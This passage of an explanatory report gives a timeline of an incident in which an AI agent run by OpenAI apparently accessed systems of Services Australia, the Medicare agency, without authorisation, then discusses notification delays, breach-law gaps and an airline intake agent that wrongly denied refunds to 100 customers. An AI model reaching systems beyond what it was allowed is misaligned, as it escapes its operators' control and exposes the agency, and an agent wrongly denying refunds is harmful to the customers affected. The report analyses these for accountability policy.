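| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 55 |
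| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 93 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 98 |

Neither side seems to have noticed for up to 55 days. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, so it had kept a record that nobody had examined for this purpose. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also look at why the government's systems had missed the access.

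For at least the next 29 days, the agency did not know what OpenAI knew. This is the clearest failure to notify, and Albanese criticised the company for it. The government was responsible for some of the later delay, because the news took another nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

A familiar type of breach law might not have helped. GDPR Article 33, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it learns of a personal-data breach to notify the regulator. A rule like this would not apply if the agent accessed no personal data. It also places the duty on the organisation responsible for the data, which in this case didn't know about the access. A rule designed for agents would need to require the company running the agent to give notice once it learns of unauthorised access, whether or not the files contain personal data.

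The email was also a poor handoff. OpenAI described the problem and offered supporting evidence, but it wrote to an address for tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Neither side could treat the problem as handed over until someone at the agency had accepted it.

The airline could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a sample of old cases shows that the intake agent wrongly denied refunds to 100 customers, most of them will not know they have anything to contest. The airline needs to assign someone to tell them within a set time after it discovers the error.
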